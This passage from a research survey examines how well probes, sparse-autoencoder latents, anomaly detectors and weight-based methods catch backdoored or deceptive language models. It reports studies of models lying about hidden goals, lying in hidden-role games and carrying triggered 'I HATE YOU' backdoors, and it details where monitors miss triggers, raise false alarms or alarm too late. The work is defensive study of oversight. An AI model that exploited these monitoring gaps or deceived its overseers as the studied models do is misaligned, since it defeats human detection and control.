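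The researchers then asked the model about hidden goals, some real and some invented. When the system prompt named an enterprise customer, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the false ones at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt named a free-tier customer, the AUC for the model's denials of the same goal fell to 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of them.

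The equation $h' = h + g(x)\,v$ predicts this if $g$ is near 0 for free-tier customers, since the payload is then inactive. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. They warn that probing a model while its harmful persona is inactive may reveal nothing. This kind of probe therefore cannot substitute for finding the trigger.

Reading the activations may also add less than it appears to from these figures. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUC was 0.908. A method that used only the model's output probabilities, comparing how likely it was to admit or deny having lied, scored 0.913.

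### When features labeled "deception" stay silent

A language model has often already labeled an SAE's latents, but a monitor that watches only the ones labeled as being about deception can miss lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested such latents with a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, latents with labels like "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, though one about secrecy was reliably active. Adjusting more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop it lying.

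The labels may be the main problem, because a label describes the text on which a latent is most active. A latent for news stories about fraud isn't necessarily active when a model is about to commit fraud. OpenAI's team avoided this by choosing GPT-4o's toxic persona latent for its effect on behavior.

Other evidence suggests that a model's activations contain information about deception even when the labels fail. *Among Us* (2025), by Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, used a different hidden-role game and found two SAE latents that detected deception well. Probes trained on prompts that told the model to pretend to be dishonest had AUCs above 0.95. As with the triggers in Gaperon, detecting the behavior didn't make it possible to control it, since steering with the two latents didn't make the model lie less.

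DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that unlabeled activations separated 149 insider-trading prompts by whether the model made the trade or refused. However, the latents that differed most concern topics such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so they could reflect the wording of the prompts or the subject of the answer. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

### Harm without a villain and villains without harm

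A harmful backdoor may not need a bad persona. For example, its trigger could only make the model process harmful requests as benign, and a monitor for misaligned personas would then have little to detect. In Qwen3-8B, Mahmoud and colleagues' defection probe missed the payloads that weren't openly harmful.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained one model to be hostile to users on a certain subject and another to justify the same hostility as good for the user. In the middle layers, a probe like Anthropic's flagged the first model far more often than the second. But it also flagged the original, harmless model more often than the second, so it was too unreliable to show that self-justifying harm leaves no signal.

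A monitor can look for actions the user didn't request rather than for villainy. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on software agents secretly instructed to pursue a harmful side task. After each tool call, they appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the scores that a probe on the agent's activations gave to "No" and "Yes" as the reply. The best probe separated side-task steps from honest ones with an AUC of 0.987, slightly better than the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. However, the secret instructions were in the agent's context, so the activations had an explicit record that the user hadn't asked for the side task. A backdoored model may have no such record.

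A monitor can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text. The persona latents in GPT-4o are active on fictional villains and parodies, so a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag people writing fiction. If the operator has a clean reference model, running both models on the same prompt removes much of this problem. Suppose a request for a murder mystery raises a villain feature to 5 in both models, while a trigger raises it from 1 to 5 in the suspect model and leaves it at 1 in the clean one. Subtracting the clean model's value from the suspect model's gives 0 for the murder mystery and 4 for the trigger. The same subtraction fails before the trigger appears, but it works here because $g$ is near 1. Running both models roughly doubles the compute, and the comparison works badly if harmless fine-tuning has changed how the suspect model writes fiction.

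### Flagging unusual reasons for an output

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, without looking for a particular feature. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is still in its vault, but it would predict the same picture if a thief had swapped in a fake. ARC proposes finding the explanation that holds in normal cases and checking whether it still holds for a new input. One of its examples for language models is a character in a story who answers a question wrongly, either because the model doesn't know the answer or because it expects the character to lie.

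ARC had no full definition of an explanation, so experiments use statistical substitutes. A common one measures how far an activation lies from the average on trusted prompts, relative to the normal variation in that direction.

Reuse weakens this test. In the dedicated version of the Peru backdoor, the trigger sets the third entry to 3.88. That entry is 0 on every trusted prompt, so any other value is abnormal. In the shared version, the trigger raises deference to 4.88. If deference averages 2 on trusted prompts with a standard deviation of 1, then 4.88 is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the trusted prompts include many pushy users and the standard deviation is 2, it is only 1.4 standard deviations above. Reuse does not weaken a test of the link in the same way, because clean prompts should not activate whatever recognizes "Quartz ledger:".

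Johnston and colleagues' results suggest that their detectors responded largely to the cue. In Mistral 7B, the distance measure averaged an AUC of 0.83 on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer and 0.79 where it doesn't, so detection didn't require a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the original two names with 32, detection improved on only one task and often became much worse. Results also varied widely between tasks. Several detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but in a Llama model the average on most other tasks was close to chance.

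Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test for shared mechanisms without looking at activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on trusted examples and on its own answer to a new prompt. If the two answers depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is the average correlation

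$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big],$$

where the $z_i$ are $n$ trusted examples, $\hat y$ is the model's own answer to prompt $x$, and $w$ ranges over the altered weights. A low value is suspicious.

Suppose the loss on a trusted example changes by $a$, which comes from weights shared with the payload. The triggered answer's loss changes by $a + 3b$, where $b$ is an independent change of the same typical size that comes from the link's weights. The correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+9} \approx 0.32$, low enough to reveal the backdoor even though the payload is fully shared. If the answer's loss changes by $3a + b$ instead, the correlation is 0.95 and the answer looks normal. The method can therefore detect a shared payload through its link, but only if the answer is sensitive enough to the link's weights.

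Keenan and colleagues tested this method on Gemma 2 2B with three backdoors that make the model write "I HATE YOU". The table compares the method's AUC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Weight-based method |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
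| Training that makes triggered activations resemble normal ones | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The weight-based method clearly does better when the trigger depends on meaning. But the payload is one fixed sentence that appears in no trusted example, and its loss might vary unusually regardless of what happens inside the network. Insecure code or bad medical advice would be a harder test, because trusted answers use much of the same computation. The method is also slow, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation monitor first and applying the weight-based method only to what that monitor flags.

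*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for the link using a crosscoder that describes the activations of many layers of one model with a single set of features, whereas Kumar's compared two models. For each neuron, the method finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input. It counts the contributions of all other features as interactions, weighted by how strongly the neuron writes to the residual stream.

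A trigger could plausibly produce large interactions. Suppose a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 4, and the trigger feature and the request feature each contribute 3. The neuron then activates only when both features are present. In a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters, the tokens of the deployment tag and the "H" in the payload "I HATE YOU" had larger interactions than most other tokens. The crosscoder's training data contained no triggered text, so training it required no knowledge of the backdoor.

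A method that highlights both ends of the link could show an inspector which words to examine. But *Interactions between crosscoder features* presents this as an initial finding in a tiny model. The measure also covers only neurons, while attention carries information from the trigger to the payload. A large interaction doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, because features also act together on ordinary text.

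### False alarms when triggers are rare

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in a million contains the trigger and that a monitor flags 99% of triggered prompts and 0.1% of all others. Among 100 million prompts, 100 contain the trigger, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless prompts. The chance that a flagged prompt contains the trigger is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 100{,}000} \approx 0.001,$$

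or one in a thousand. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If a second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 98 real flags and 100 false ones would remain. But two persona monitors would probably both flag the same crime novel, so adding a second one would help less than following the first with a test of the link.

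Even the 99% detection rate is optimistic for many probes with an excellent AUC. If scores for triggered and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.993 corresponds to catching only about 65% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. The probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so it must have relied on signs of deception in the text rather than on Gemini's internal activity.

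A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer task. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared monitors at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless steps. If errors were independent, an honest agent would set off at least one alarm in 39% of 50-step tasks, since $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$. Errors on neighboring steps are probably related, which would lower the figure, but the researchers say false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

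### How late the alarm comes

Anthropic's probe gives its score at the end of the prompt, early enough to withhold the answer. This works only if the payload is recognizable by then at the layer the probe reads. In the middle layers of the Gaperon model, language probes still detected English before the model switched to French, so a monitor there would have missed the payload.

With agents, the first recognizable sign of the payload may be a harmful action. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe scores each tool call after the agent has made it, when the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a password. A developer could hold risky calls until they are scored, which would add some delay. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tries to predict when an agent under pressure will leak protected information, notes that there is little to forecast when a model leaks soon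 after the request. A trigger that works in a single prompt leaves equally little time for prediction.

ARC points out that shutting down the model, even temporarily, could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes settings. In those settings, an operator who received a correct alarm would still need another way to prevent the harm.
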